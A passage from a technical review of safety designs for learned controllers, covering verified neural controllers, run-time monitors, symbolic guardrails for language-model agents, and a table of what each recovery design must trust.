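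Some researchers try to prove learned controllers safe directly. *Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Dynamic Models* (2024) seeks guarantees for neural controllers of systems whose dynamics are also modeled by a neural network. *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees* (2025) extends this work to controllers that take images as input. Its method starts with a controller that has done well in tests, then trains it further so that a verifier can prove it safe. The images come from a generator that stands in for the real perception system, so the proof's relevance depends on how realistic they are.

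*What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (2023) takes a position between the two camps. It argues that a neural network alone is unlikely to count as possibly perfect, because so many adversarial attacks exist, but suggests that a network with a run-time monitor could achieve a statistical guarantee. That guarantee is useful only if the monitor also accepts most safe inputs.

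A conventional guard can easily end up with a learned part inside it, as guardrails for language-model agents show. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) argues for symbolic guardrails, which enforce explicit rules, over language models that judge each action. It points out that some supposedly deterministic guardrails still depend on a language model. GuardAgent, for example, uses one to write the guardrail's code. If nobody reviews that code, the guard may consistently enforce the wrong rules.

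The two camps' methods can be used for different hazards. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026) proposes to measure the share of critical hazards that have a barrier independent of the task policy, such as a mechanical limit or a safety-rated stop. A robot with such barriers for 15 of its 20 critical hazards would score 75%. For the other five, the company still relies on the learned task policy. However, the score gives every hazard equal weight. It also counts an independently evaluated safety filter as a barrier, so a learned filter could raise the score even if it shared a camera with the task policy.

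### What each design has to trust

A recovery policy always moves some of the trust to other components. The move is worthwhile if engineers can gather better evidence about those components than about the task policy. All four designs in the table need a correct definition of failure and good enough sensing, so the table lists only what else each design depends on.

| Design | Example | What engineers must also trust | What they no longer have to trust |
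|---|---|---|---|
| Proved simple policy | The cart's brakes | The range of braking strength; the monitor's inequality and timing | The task policy |
| Verified network | Clement and colleagues' racing-car certificate | The learned model of the car's motion and any bound on its error; the solver; that the car runs the verified networks | The task policy; the training of the certificate |
| Unverified policy with checked plans | Black-Box Simplex | The checker; its model of the machine; the first stored plan; the safety of each plan's end state | Both policies |
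| Fully learned pair | ReGuard | The simulator and its safety margins; the monitor's scores near danger; the fallback policy's success after takeover; that real use resembles the tests | Nothing completely: the guardrail works without access to the task policy's internals, but the failure rate still depends on how that policy behaves |
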